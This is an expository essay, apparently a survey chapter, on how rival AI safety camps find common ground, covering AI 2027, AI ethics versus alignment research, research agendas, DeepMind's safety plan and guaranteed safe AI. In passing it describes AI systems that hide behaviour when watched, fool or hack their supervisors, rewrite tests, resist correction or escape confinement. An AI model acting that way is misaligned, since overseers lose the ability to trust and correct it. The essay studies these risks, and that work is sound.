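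The method differs from a debate because both sides have to sign the text, which gives them a reason to ask what a vague sentence means. The authors therefore define "strong AGI" near the beginning as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do almost everything people do faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI arrives, and that the world would not be normal if someone built and deployed such a system within a decade.

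This moves the disagreement to whether strong AGI could arrive, and how. Kapoor and Narayanan think that nobody can produce it in a laboratory just by making language models larger, because it would have to learn from the real world, and that takes time. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if strong AGI arrives within the decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful, which is a clearer concession than most participants in the MIRI conversations obtained from each other.

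All five also want AI developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to check the systems, and governments to employ people who understand them. They oppose giving current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They all think a rapid improvement in AI that a company kept secret would be dangerous, although only *AI 2027* predicts that AI research by AI will cause one.

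### The same sentence for different reasons

Alignment is the clearest example of both sides accepting the same claims for different reasons. All five agree that nobody has solved alignment for current systems, that tests often miss misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat any AI system as possibly misaligned. They also support more research on aligning AI and on controlling it if alignment fails.

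The two sides disagree about whether alignment is necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is helpful but that other controls can manage the effects of AI. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that control without alignment does not seem particularly hard. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers it extremely important to solve alignment before then. Both sides would tell a foundation with ten million dollars to fund alignment research, but for the last million, one might prefer better monitoring software and the other a theory of how models form goals.

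In November 2025, all five also wrote that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed because they do not expect it any time soon. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* only barely agreed, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 in April, and with that date he could not consistently have called an arrival before 2029 improbable, so the five might not have been able to agree on the statement then.

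They also disagreed about what test scores would show. Both groups expected AI to outperform experts on most existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this would reveal little about whether AI could replace a software engineer, because the problems leave out so much of the job. The *AI 2027* authors accepted that there was a gap between benchmarks and real work, but thought some benchmarks were important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research. High scores would therefore confirm a forecast both groups shared without resolving their disagreement about what the scores meant.

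### Opponents can be wrong together

Opponents may share a mistake, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, even though they have every reason to spot each other's errors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts predicted that an AI would first win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. Models reached the gold standard in 2025, more than seven years before the midpoint of the two forecasts.

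The shared forecast about benchmarks has done well so far. The five authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on all the benchmarks in the leading companies' 2025 model reports, and perhaps on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the player must work out. The ARC Prize Foundation released that test in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a new model had scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up. The score was 99.9 per cent with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context.

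Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about benchmarks have also found support. In *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), Epoch AI rated the well-known programming benchmark of that name as flawed. OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's harder problems and found that at least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These faults do not show, however, that models which do well on sound benchmarks are bad at programming.

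The statement on autonomy looks weaker. It held that, until strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and would not be able to work on its own for long periods. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated that one model could complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Those hours measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can run without help, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people at OpenAI had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with the description of AI as a tool, because hundreds of agents pursued a plan that their developer had not asked for.

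The paper does not define a "long period", which leaves its claim open to interpretation. It also allows that an AI might still fail to book a flight in 2029. Completing a 16-hour programming task does not rule that out, because a system can do difficult work on average and still sometimes make mistakes that a travel agent would not.

The forecast about science may be the first to fail. All five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. If mathematics counts as a science and even a small share of these results are new and important, the forecast has failed for mathematics more than two years early.

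Evidence from the laboratory sciences is more mixed. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in The New York Times that month, reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. In AI research itself, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Whether AI worked "independently" in these cases depends heavily on what the word means, and the five authors did not define it, though they had defined strong AGI.

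### Whether there is a middle position

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology that it is surprisingly hard for a reader who finds both sides persuasive to settle halfway between them. They saw the two positions as different accounts of what causes what, so someone who takes parts of each may end up with contradictory beliefs.

Their example was AI that improves itself. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, considered it a crux and was surprised that Kapoor and Narayanan barely mentioned it. They replied that it matters little to them because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system. An AI that redesigns itself still has to wait for a clinical trial to finish or a law to change. If they are right, assuming self-improvement at half the speed Alexander expects would be a compromise that doesn't address the disagreement, because the effects would be slow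 even at full speed.

The two sides could also misread each other. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Alexander answered that there was no particular reason for evolution to have pushed human brains to the limit of either skill. Kapoor and Narayanan said this missed their point, because by human ability they meant what people can do with their tools, including AI. After reading his reply several times, they still could not tell exactly where they disagreed with him.

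The prediction about persuasion, at least, can be tested soon. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed debate champions and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, with two caveats. Their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which giving to charity may not be, and it allowed the humans to use simple automated tools.

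They described disagreement even about present facts, such as how fast people are adopting AI. Enthusiasts point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. Both numbers can be true, because people can try a product without changing how they work, so they want better measurement of the present before more forecasts. They also prefer live, moderated conversations to exchanges of essays, because each person can ask what the other means.

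Their case against a middle position is less convincing when applied to their own essay. They explain that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one set and doubt the other, even if averaging two dates makes no sense. Someone could take a middle position by thinking that businesses will take decades to adopt AI, but that nobody will be able to control a superhuman system that a laboratory builds in the meantime.

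Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that agreement on policy matters more than agreement on beliefs. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has taken a similar approach. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* aims to provide an "analytic common ground" that gets past disputes over definitions. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) consider the debates polarised and want them to focus on building concrete strategies. They argue that people will benefit from AI only under two interdependent conditions. Humans must be able to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers must keep relations stable enough for anyone to build such an arrangement.

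Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 and someone who expects slow adoption could both accept those conditions, because neither condition includes a date. Rival governments could perhaps accept them too. Yuan (2026), a research assistant at Fudan University, introduced a Chinese edition of the paper and highlighted its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid losing the ability to determine their own course.

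These aims are easy to share because they are broad, but that also makes them hard to use. For example, Predd and colleagues ask for "meaningful agency", and two governments could agree to that but disagree about whether a minister who always follows an AI's advice still has it.

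## 2023 to 2026: When camps disagree about values as well as facts

The common-ground statement was written by people who differed mainly over what AI would do. A dispute that became prominent in 2023 was also about what people should care about. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of its critics were researchers who also work on the dangers of AI. They objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harm that AI companies were already causing.

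These critics came from AI ethics, a field that studies biased decisions, surveillance, the treatment of workers and other social effects of AI. If a company uses a model to screen job applicants, an ethics researcher wants to know which applicants the model wrongly rejects and who is responsible for the mistake. An alignment researcher is more likely to ask what the same methods would produce in a much more capable system.

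### What each side says about the other

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists complaints that ethics researchers make about alignment researchers. They accuse alignment researchers of believing the industry's hype and of putting probabilities on catastrophes without evidence. They also describe alignment researchers as a narrow group, mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, who are likely to overlook harm to other people. They say that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people being harmed now, and that it helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and encouraging rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

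Alignment researchers answer that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI with insults instead of arguments. They say that if such systems are coming, working only on present harms is pointless. Some ethics researchers trace the ideas behind alignment to eugenics. Alignment researchers consider this unfair, and add that preventing a catastrophe would be worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believed.

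Bristow and colleagues think the dispute stems partly from a disagreement about facts. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this extremely unlikely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. The two groups also have different values. Alignment research mostly reflects the utilitarian aim of protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Ethics researchers also think developers have considerable control over how AI affects society, whereas alignment researchers tend to see developers as constrained by competition.

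Even so, Bristow and colleagues reject the picture of two camps. Open-source developers, security professionals and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible fit neither description. Someone can believe that AI will soon do most paid work and still doubt that it will escape control. Ethics and alignment researchers also agree on some things. Both doubt that companies will take responsibility seriously, support many of the same regulations, and worry that design flaws built in now will be hard to undo. Bristow and colleagues fear that repeating the stereotype could make it true, so they encourage researchers to speak up when they agree with the other side.

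### How far apart the fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the division by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers, from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers, about one in ten of which used keywords from both lists. They then studied the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

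About 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. The separate figures for each field imply that about 47 of every 100 collaborations were within safety, 36 were within ethics and 17 were between the two. If the same people had chosen their partners at random, about 49 of every 100 collaborations would have been between the two fields.

The method probably exaggerates the gap. An author's label comes from the keywords in her papers, so two people who always write together automatically get the same label. And 51 per cent of the authors in the network used keywords from both fields, which fits the claim that many researchers match neither stereotype.

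Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors accounted for 58 per cent of the connections. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the division between the fields. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent in a randomly labelled network. Only 15 per cent of ethics-ethics pairs were connected within five steps, though, so ethics researchers were slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers.

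Researchers can also use results from people they have never written a paper with, and this matters more for cumulative progress than co-authorship does. Roytburg and Miller left out citations because citations are a noisy signal of influence. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines how AI ethics and AI safety papers refer to each other's field. Most papers never mention the other field, including 75 per cent of those in ethics. Open hostility is rare in print. Among papers that do mention the other field, 5.5 per cent of those in ethics reject its whole way of framing the problem, compared with 0.9 per cent in safety.

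*Whose Safety?* (2026) partly tests the complaint that safety research crowds out ethics. The number of safety papers grew from 34 (0.5 per cent of accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Safety therefore did not displace ethics at these conferences, although the counts do not measure funding or press coverage. The two fields grew in different places. The three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers, and only 30 of the 3,307 safety and ethics papers at the four main machine learning conferences focused on race.

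### Values inside the results

In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript marked as not yet peer-reviewed, philosopher Leonard Dung argues that moral and political values affect the results of alignment research as well as the choice of topic. His argument also applies to the experimenters in the software example, who might say that disagreements about values don't concern them because they only measure whether a model does what its designers intend.

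One of his reasons is what the philosopher Heather Douglas calls inductive risk. Researchers can never be certain of a conclusion, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The company that consulted Dana and Emil wanted at least a 0.9 chance that its alignment method worked. That threshold makes sense if releasing a dangerous system is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should demand 0.99, so even Dana's estimate of 0.93 would be too low. More data about the system could change the estimate, but the company could not use it to choose the threshold.

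His other reason is that alignment researchers make "mixed claims", the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's term for empirical claims that have a value judgement built into one of their concepts. "This training makes models more helpful" is a mixed claim. Dung suggests that users may underrate long, careful answers because reading them takes effort. The training may therefore make models more helpful in the sense that users rate them highly, but not in the sense that they actually help users more.

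Dung accepts that this does not apply equally to all alignment research. Studies of the inner workings of very simple models may involve few moral judgements. Counting rewritten tests is also fairly unlikely to cause disagreement, since nearly everyone would call rewriting tests cheating.

Researchers could restate mixed claims as conditional results, such as "if harmless means what these raters judged harmless, this method makes models more harmless". Dung does not rule this out in principle, but he says alignment researchers seldom do it. None of the abstracts of the experimental studies he discusses identifies an assumption as ethical. He acknowledges that confirming the pattern would take a comprehensive review.

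Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", and that 91 per cent did not refer to a specific group whose values the AI should follow. In 82 per cent, preferences stood in for values. Typically, a person or another model chose the better of two answers.

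These figures are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations from four influential ones, three of which were about training AI on human preferences or feedback, so the sample was bound to include many papers about preferences. Two annotators read each paper, and they agreed on whether it defined values only 75 per cent of the time. If each had answered "no" at random 79 per cent of the time, they would still have agreed on about 67 per cent of the papers.

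Some alignment researchers also leave values undefined on purpose. In one forum exchange, a researcher argued that the aim is to make AI carry out a particular task as people intended, and that markets, laws and public pressure can determine which tasks it gets. On this view, a system that must maximise "the good" needs an almost perfect definition of it, but one that does limited tasks and respects common sense can manage with a rougher understanding. The other participant replied that common sense includes moral and social common sense, so it may be almost as hard to build. The first view seems right for repairing software but less convincing for a chatbot that advises millions of people about their families, because they disagree about what good advice is.

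### When people agree on the facts

Stating a factual premise can help settle a dispute by showing people what to test, but stating a value does not. For example, suppose Fay and George can fund either an audit of a biased welfare system or research on preventing a disaster. The audit would certainly protect 1,000 people from serious harm, all of them already badly off. The research would reduce the chance of an equally serious harm to all eight billion people by one in four million, which protects 2,000 people on average, one in ten of them already badly off.

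Fay counts everyone equally and chooses the research. George gives three times as much weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. He values the audit at 3,000 and the research at 2,400 (200 × 3 + 1,800), so he chooses the audit. They agree on every fact, and no experiment would give either of them a reason to switch.

They can still work out when their values would lead them to different choices. Both would choose the audit if the research protected fewer than 1,000 people on average, and both would choose the research if it protected more than 2,500. Evidence can therefore lead them to agree on what to fund, even though it cannot show whose values are right. If Fay also counted future generations, she would choose the research at a much lower probability, so they would disagree over a wider range.

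The example also shows why people's values are hard to infer from the work they choose. Someone who shares Fay's values but thinks the disaster is practically impossible would choose the audit too. Many ethics researchers consider uncontrollable AI very unlikely, so some of what looks like a conflict of values may be the factual dispute that Bristow and colleagues describe.

### Living with different values

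Dung wants researchers to state the value assumptions that most affect their results and to examine how other reasonable assumptions would change those results. One paper that Smart and colleagues read comes close to this. It described a method OpenAI used to train GPT-3 on human feedback and acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers. A reader who objects to the choice of group can accept the method and repeat it with different people. But authors cannot list every assumption, and they need values to decide which to mention.

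Being open about values also doesn't settle who should choose them. Dung suggests asking ethicists and citizens' panels, large representative groups that hear from experts before they deliberate. He would treat the public's views as one consideration among several. He also wants more public funding, because companies that profit from AI do most of the leading alignment research. *Managing Values in Science* (2026) goes further and argues that systematically tying scientists' judgements to democratically endorsed values would have a significant drawback.

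In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three technical methods, namely crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers using a written list of principles. They concluded that when reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct, or makes that answer politically legitimate.

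Another response is to accept several standards of success. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, instead of the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. It describes many systems that serve different ends within norms that limit harm and benefit everyone. An AI tutor that gives a student the answer might fail by the standards of teaching even if the student prefers that. People would still argue about what a good tutor does, but they would not first have to agree on a theory of human values. This approach helps less with the alignment camp's central worry, because an agent that resists being switched off is dangerous in any role.

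Researchers can also look for technical work that both sides want and can use without accepting each other's priorities. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to audit systems for bias. An ethics researcher might use it to find that a hiring model is inferring race from postcodes, and an alignment researcher might use it to find that the same model can recognise when someone is testing it.

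They also propose shared benchmarks that would test, for example, whether a model treats groups fairly and resists attempts to get around its safeguards. Suppose one model scores 90 for resistance and 70 for fairness, while another scores 75 and 85. The models tie at 80 if both tests count equally, but any other weighting produces a winner, and people who disagree about values may choose different weights. Publishing the two scores separately avoids the need to agree on weights and lets researchers in each field use the results they care about.

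A company that can release only one of the models still has to choose. Governments have a similar problem with money. Bristow and colleagues suggest making different teams or departments responsible for different risks, so that they can all work without first agreeing on which risk matters most, but somebody still has to divide the budget between them.

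## 2023 to 2026: Shared problem lists and planning assumptions without a common theory

In November 2023 a new index of AI safety research reported that the field had no record of current work, which is needed to divide a research budget sensibly. Researchers did not generally know what others were doing or why, which projects had ended, or which had continued under another name. One of the index's compilers, who had been told five years earlier that the field was pre-paradigmatic, now agreed because the active agendas had changed completely since then.

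The index listed every active agenda the compilers could find, and it grew into an annual review by Arb Research, a research consultancy. It didn't require the camps to agree on anything. Other projects between 2023 and 2026 had similarly modest aims, such as listing problems many researchers wanted solved or stating the assumptions behind a plan.

### A record of what people are doing

A typical entry in the 2023 index summarized an agenda in one sentence, then gave its theory of change, some of the people involved and an estimate of how many worked on it full time. It also listed recent results, published criticisms and funding sources. One entry covered John Wentworth's research into whether different kinds of mind learn similar concepts from the same world. If they do, people may not have to worry about whether an AGI will know what they mean by "love". The compilers guessed that two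 people worked on this full time.

The index's compilers guessed that about a thousand people were working on what they called prosaic alignment, which in practice meant adjusting a model's outputs by further training. This was the largest entry, but the compilers had never seen the companies involved state a theory of change for it, so they wrote one themselves. It assumed that progress is generally smooth, that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment, and that models do not easily learn to deceive.

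*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) includes three judgements in most entries: which of thirteen standard problems the agenda would help with if it succeeded, what kind of work it mainly involved, such as engineering or mathematics, and how difficult alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter. Some research is meant for an optimistic case, in which models reveal their real reasoning and deception is hard to learn, while other research is meant for a worst case, in which power-seeking is common and systems hide messages from their overseers. Readers who expect the worst case can use the difficulty judgement to see which agendas were not designed for it.

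The 2024 edition also had a "graveyard" of inactive agendas and teams, including MIRI's agent foundations team, although some of that team's former members were still working on alignment elsewhere. The compilers renamed prosaic alignment "iterative alignment" because they thought a name should be acceptable to the people it describes.

People could also correct what the compilers had written about them. One researcher, whose premises had been described wrongly, made two points he had not needed to make before. His agenda was for a pessimistic case, not the worst case, and it was meant to clarify most of the listed problems rather than solve them.

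The record has limits as evidence. The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and they warned readers not to mistake activity for progress. After the 2025 edition appeared, someone from the company AE Studio reported that the company's entry listed three of its publications under titles that did not exist and cited a nonexistent critique. Such errors are easy to fix when the people concerned read the record, but they are more worrying when the readers are newcomers who rely on it because they do not yet know the field.

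### Problems that rivals already want solved

A shared record lets researchers find each other's work but doesn't give them a reason to value it. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks researchers should get other camps to value their work by solving problems those camps already consider important.

Kwa objected to Wentworth's advice to newcomers that, in a field without a paradigm, they would have to spend a lot of effort explaining their ways of thinking. Wentworth considered this a necessary step towards creating a paradigm. Kwa thinks Wentworth misreads Kuhn, for whom a paradigm wins by solving problems that researchers already regard as acute, not by researchers talking until they settle on a weighted average of their views.

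Kwa recommends talking to rival camps to find out which problems they want solved, so that a researcher can work on those problems with her own methods. He divides the field into five clusters, represented by Soares, Hendrycks, Christiano, the machine learning researcher Jan Leike and the interpretability researcher David Bau. He suggests looking for problems that people in each cluster recognise as important. He adds that a researcher first needs to develop her own approach by solving some problems with it.

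The history of the Leyden jar fits this advice, since people wanted to know why the jar shocked them whether or not they accepted Franklin's theory.

Electricians could also see whether an explanation of the jar worked, which is harder to do in alignment. Suppose the experimenters and the mathematicians from the software example both want to detect a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. One team secretly trains such a model, and other teams try to find out what it is hiding. Everyone can agree in advance on what counts as finding it. If the experimenters succeed every time, the mathematicians should accept that the experimenters' methods find planted behaviour, but they may doubt that those methods would find behaviour a more capable system had learned to hide for itself.

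The contest would still help by narrowing a general dispute about experiments to one about planted and natural deception. But Kwa's criterion requires researchers to agree both on which problems matter and on when a problem has been solved, and the first agreement is much easier to reach.

### Lists that many people could sign

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) is one of the longest lists of problems. It divides 18 challenges into more than 200 research questions. Usman Anwar, David Krueger and more than 30 co-authors from language research, machine learning and AI safety wrote it.

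Seven challenges concern scientific understanding, such as how to estimate what a model can do. Six concern development and deployment methods, including the weaknesses of further training and of tests. The other five are social as well as technical, and include malicious use, economic disruption and whose values a model should have. An ethics researcher and an alignment researcher could both find their work on this list.

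Focusing on large language models made it easier to agree on a list of problems. Researchers can all examine these models, and they can ask why safety training fails without first deciding whether the models will become superintelligent. But those who expect dangerous systems to work differently, or who think a theory of ideal reasoners must come first, will think the list skips more basic questions.

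The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also faced political obstacles. It came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China. Participants came from universities, AI companies and government safety institutes, and the organisers included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The text built on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had chaired with the backing of 33 governments. A drafting group revised the text using participants' comments.

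It sorted research by when people would use it. The first group covers building trustworthy systems, the second covers assessing their risks, and the third covers monitoring them and intervening after release. It also looked for research that competitors would have a selfish reason to share. Rival aircraft manufacturers exchange safety information because a crash can hurt them all, and AI companies or governments might do the same with methods for detecting dangerous behaviour.

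Participants could agree on both documents because the documents are about what to study. They did not have to say how likely a catastrophe was, when AGI would arrive, or whether companies should slow down. Better tests could appeal to people who wanted to halt development as well as to those who wanted to be first to build AGI.

The number of signatures on a problem list is weaker evidence than it seems that the camps share problems. Suppose three camps each name the six problems they consider most important, and no problem is named twice. Everyone could sign the combined list of 18, because it includes everything their own camp named. Yet no problem on it is important to more than one camp, so none meets Kwa's criterion. Asking each participant to rank the problems, and publishing the rankings by camp, could show whether the real lists contain shared priorities.

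A list of problems can also rest on premises. The thirteen problems in the annual reviews come from David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, who published them in 2023 with his plan for solving them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) acknowledges that they reflect one particular view of the field. For example, one problem is that a capable agent has reasons to resist correction. A researcher who doubts that AI systems will be such agents may not accept this as a problem. In the 2024 edition, the entry for iterative alignment lists none of the thirteen and notes that the agenda implicitly questions the whole framing.

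### Searching where the light is

In December 2024, Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* gave a much harsher account of which problems researchers choose. It compares researchers to a man who loses his keys in a dark park and looks for them under a street lamp because he can see better there. Wentworth argued that most of the field had been working on problems where progress was easy, and that this progress had little to do with what would make a superintelligent system dangerous.

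He didn't think this required anyone to be dishonest. A newcomer who tries the hardest problem will probably have nothing to show after a year, while someone who picks an easier one can publish a paper, win a grant and train students. After a few rounds of this, most researchers and most of the people who judge them will have chosen easy problems. He wanted the field to recruit people with the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who might be able to make progress on the hard ones.

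If he is right, a shared list of problems will not help much, because everyone could agree that a problem is acute and still work on something else.

The 2025 review provides a rough check by counting how many agendas address each of the thirteen problems. An agenda can count towards several problems.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals that a system learns in training fail to carry over to new situations | 29 |
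| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are complex and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Capable agents tend to seek resources and protect themselves | 8 |
| A confined AGI might escape | 8 |
| A capable agent has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Each of the other six problems | 0 to 4 |

The first three problems account for 79 of the 128 links between agendas and problems, or about 62 per cent. This concentration is not evidence that people avoid the hard topics, because two of the three problems are close to what Wentworth worries about. He could answer that an agenda can be about a hard problem in name only, for instance if it tests whether a chatbot flatters people and calls this research on AI deceiving its supervisors.

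The count also gives an agenda with two researchers the same weight as one with hundreds. Its compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that is already clear enough to write a paper about.

One reply to Wentworth is that the people he criticises may disagree with him about where a solution is likely to be found. A researcher like Dana, who is 90 per cent sure that lessons from present systems carry over to stronger ones, is by her own premises working on the hard problem when she runs an experiment, rather than avoiding it. Wentworth's account of incentives could explain why so many people hold her view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

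Research that tackles the hardest parts of alignment directly also has a poor record. MIRI spent years on agent foundations, but its team had shut down by 2024, and Soares, who led MIRI for much of that time, never claimed that the team had solved the problem. This doesn't prove the approach was wrong, since a hard problem may need more people or more time, but it weakens the case for telling most newcomers to follow it.

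It can also be sensible to start under the lamp. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that the keys are there, but a search would find them nine times out of ten if they are. If they are in the dark, a search would find them one time in twenty. Searching under the lamp then has a 9 per cent chance of success (0.1 × 0.9), compared with 4.5 per cent for searching in the dark (0.9 × 0.05).

If the man searches under the lamp and finds nothing, however, the chance that the keys are there falls to about 1 per cent, so a second search in the light would have a 1 per cent chance of success, compared with 4.9 per cent in the dark. Wentworth therefore needs to show only that enough people are already studying tractable problems for the next researcher to be more useful elsewhere, not that studying them was a mistake. A record of the field is useful for answering this kind of question.

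### Five assumptions behind a plan

Companies that build AI have to plan for safety without waiting for the camps to agree about where to search. In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan of about 145 pages. They concentrated on misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. They stated five assumptions near the beginning and explained how the plan depends on them.

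| Assumption | What it means for the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using methods much like today's | Improving existing safety techniques is worthwhile |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | Supervision has to work on systems that know more than their supervisors |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and it could be soon | Researchers should favour measures that a company could put in place quickly |
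| AI may speed up AI research | Safety research has to speed up as well, probably with help from AI |
| Capability will not jump far ahead without a large increase in computing power or research effort | Researchers can test safety measures on each generation of systems and fix what fails |

Much of the plan depends on the last assumption, approximate continuity. Suppose an AI system can reliably check the work of a successor that scores up to 20 points higher than itself on some scale of ability. A company wants to get from a system that scores 100 to one that scores 200. If it can advance in steps of 20, it needs five new generations, and the previous generation can check each one. If one training run takes it from 120 to 180, it has no trustworthy checker for the new system.

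If such jumps are likely, the company should spend less on experiments with a chain of checkers and more on methods that do not depend on the previous generation, such as the mathematicians' research into a theory that would hold at any level of ability. It might also go more slowly, capping the size of each training run to keep the steps small.

Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress is continuous relative to the effort that goes into it, not relative to calendar time. They also assume that AI may speed up research, so the company might go through all five generations in a year. Each step would still be small enough to learn from, but people would have only about ten weeks to check a system and correct its faults before building the next one, which might not be enough.

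Christiano and Yudkowsky debated sudden jumps for months in 2021 without settling the question. Shah and colleagues did not settle it either, but someone who sides with Yudkowsky can now identify the parts of the plan that depend on continuous progress and evaluate the rest separately. For example, limits on who can access a dangerous model may still be useful after a jump.

An individual can do the same on a smaller scale. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) lists six claims that its author considered important but not widely accepted. The first is that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". He omitted the usual caveats to make the claims easier to read, and expected some people to find each one obvious and others to find it obviously false. Such a list is helpful because it is easy to disagree with. But readers can't tell how much depends on a claim unless the author also explains what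 he would do differently if it were false, as Shah and colleagues did.

### Guarantees with three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, goes further by proposing a three-part safety case for AI systems in which every premise has a fixed place. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, according to the world model, and produces a proof or other certificate that people can inspect.

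Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a chemical tank that can withstand 10 bar. In the world model, pressure rises by at most 2 bar a minute while the heater is on, and falls as soon as the system opens a valve. The specification is that pressure must stay below 10 bar. The system reads the pressure once a minute and opens the valve whenever the reading is 7 bar or more. If a reading is just under 7, the pressure can reach almost 9 before the next one, and then the valve opens. The verifier can therefore prove that the tank is safe.

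The proof holds only if the world model is accurate. The model left out sticking valves, so if the valve sticks, the tank may burst even though every line of the proof is correct. An engineer who worries about valves knows to repair the world model, and she can keep the specification and the verifier.

The same structure also allows weaker evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a range of options for each part. The world model can range from no explicit model to one that accounts for its own uncertainty, and the verifier can range from ordinary testing to formal proof. In principle, the experimenters could use their tests as the verifier, and the mathematicians could ask what world model those tests rely on.

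The main doubt is whether anyone can write a good enough world model for the systems that matter. Engineers can model the pressure in a tank, but they have no comparable equations for how millions of people would respond to a chatbot's advice, or for everything a hostile system might try with a laboratory's equipment. The proof covers only the routes to disaster that the model contains, so it again relies on Shimi's closedness assumption. The proposal doesn't require finding out what an AI system really believes, but people must understand the world model well enough to say which states in it are bad.

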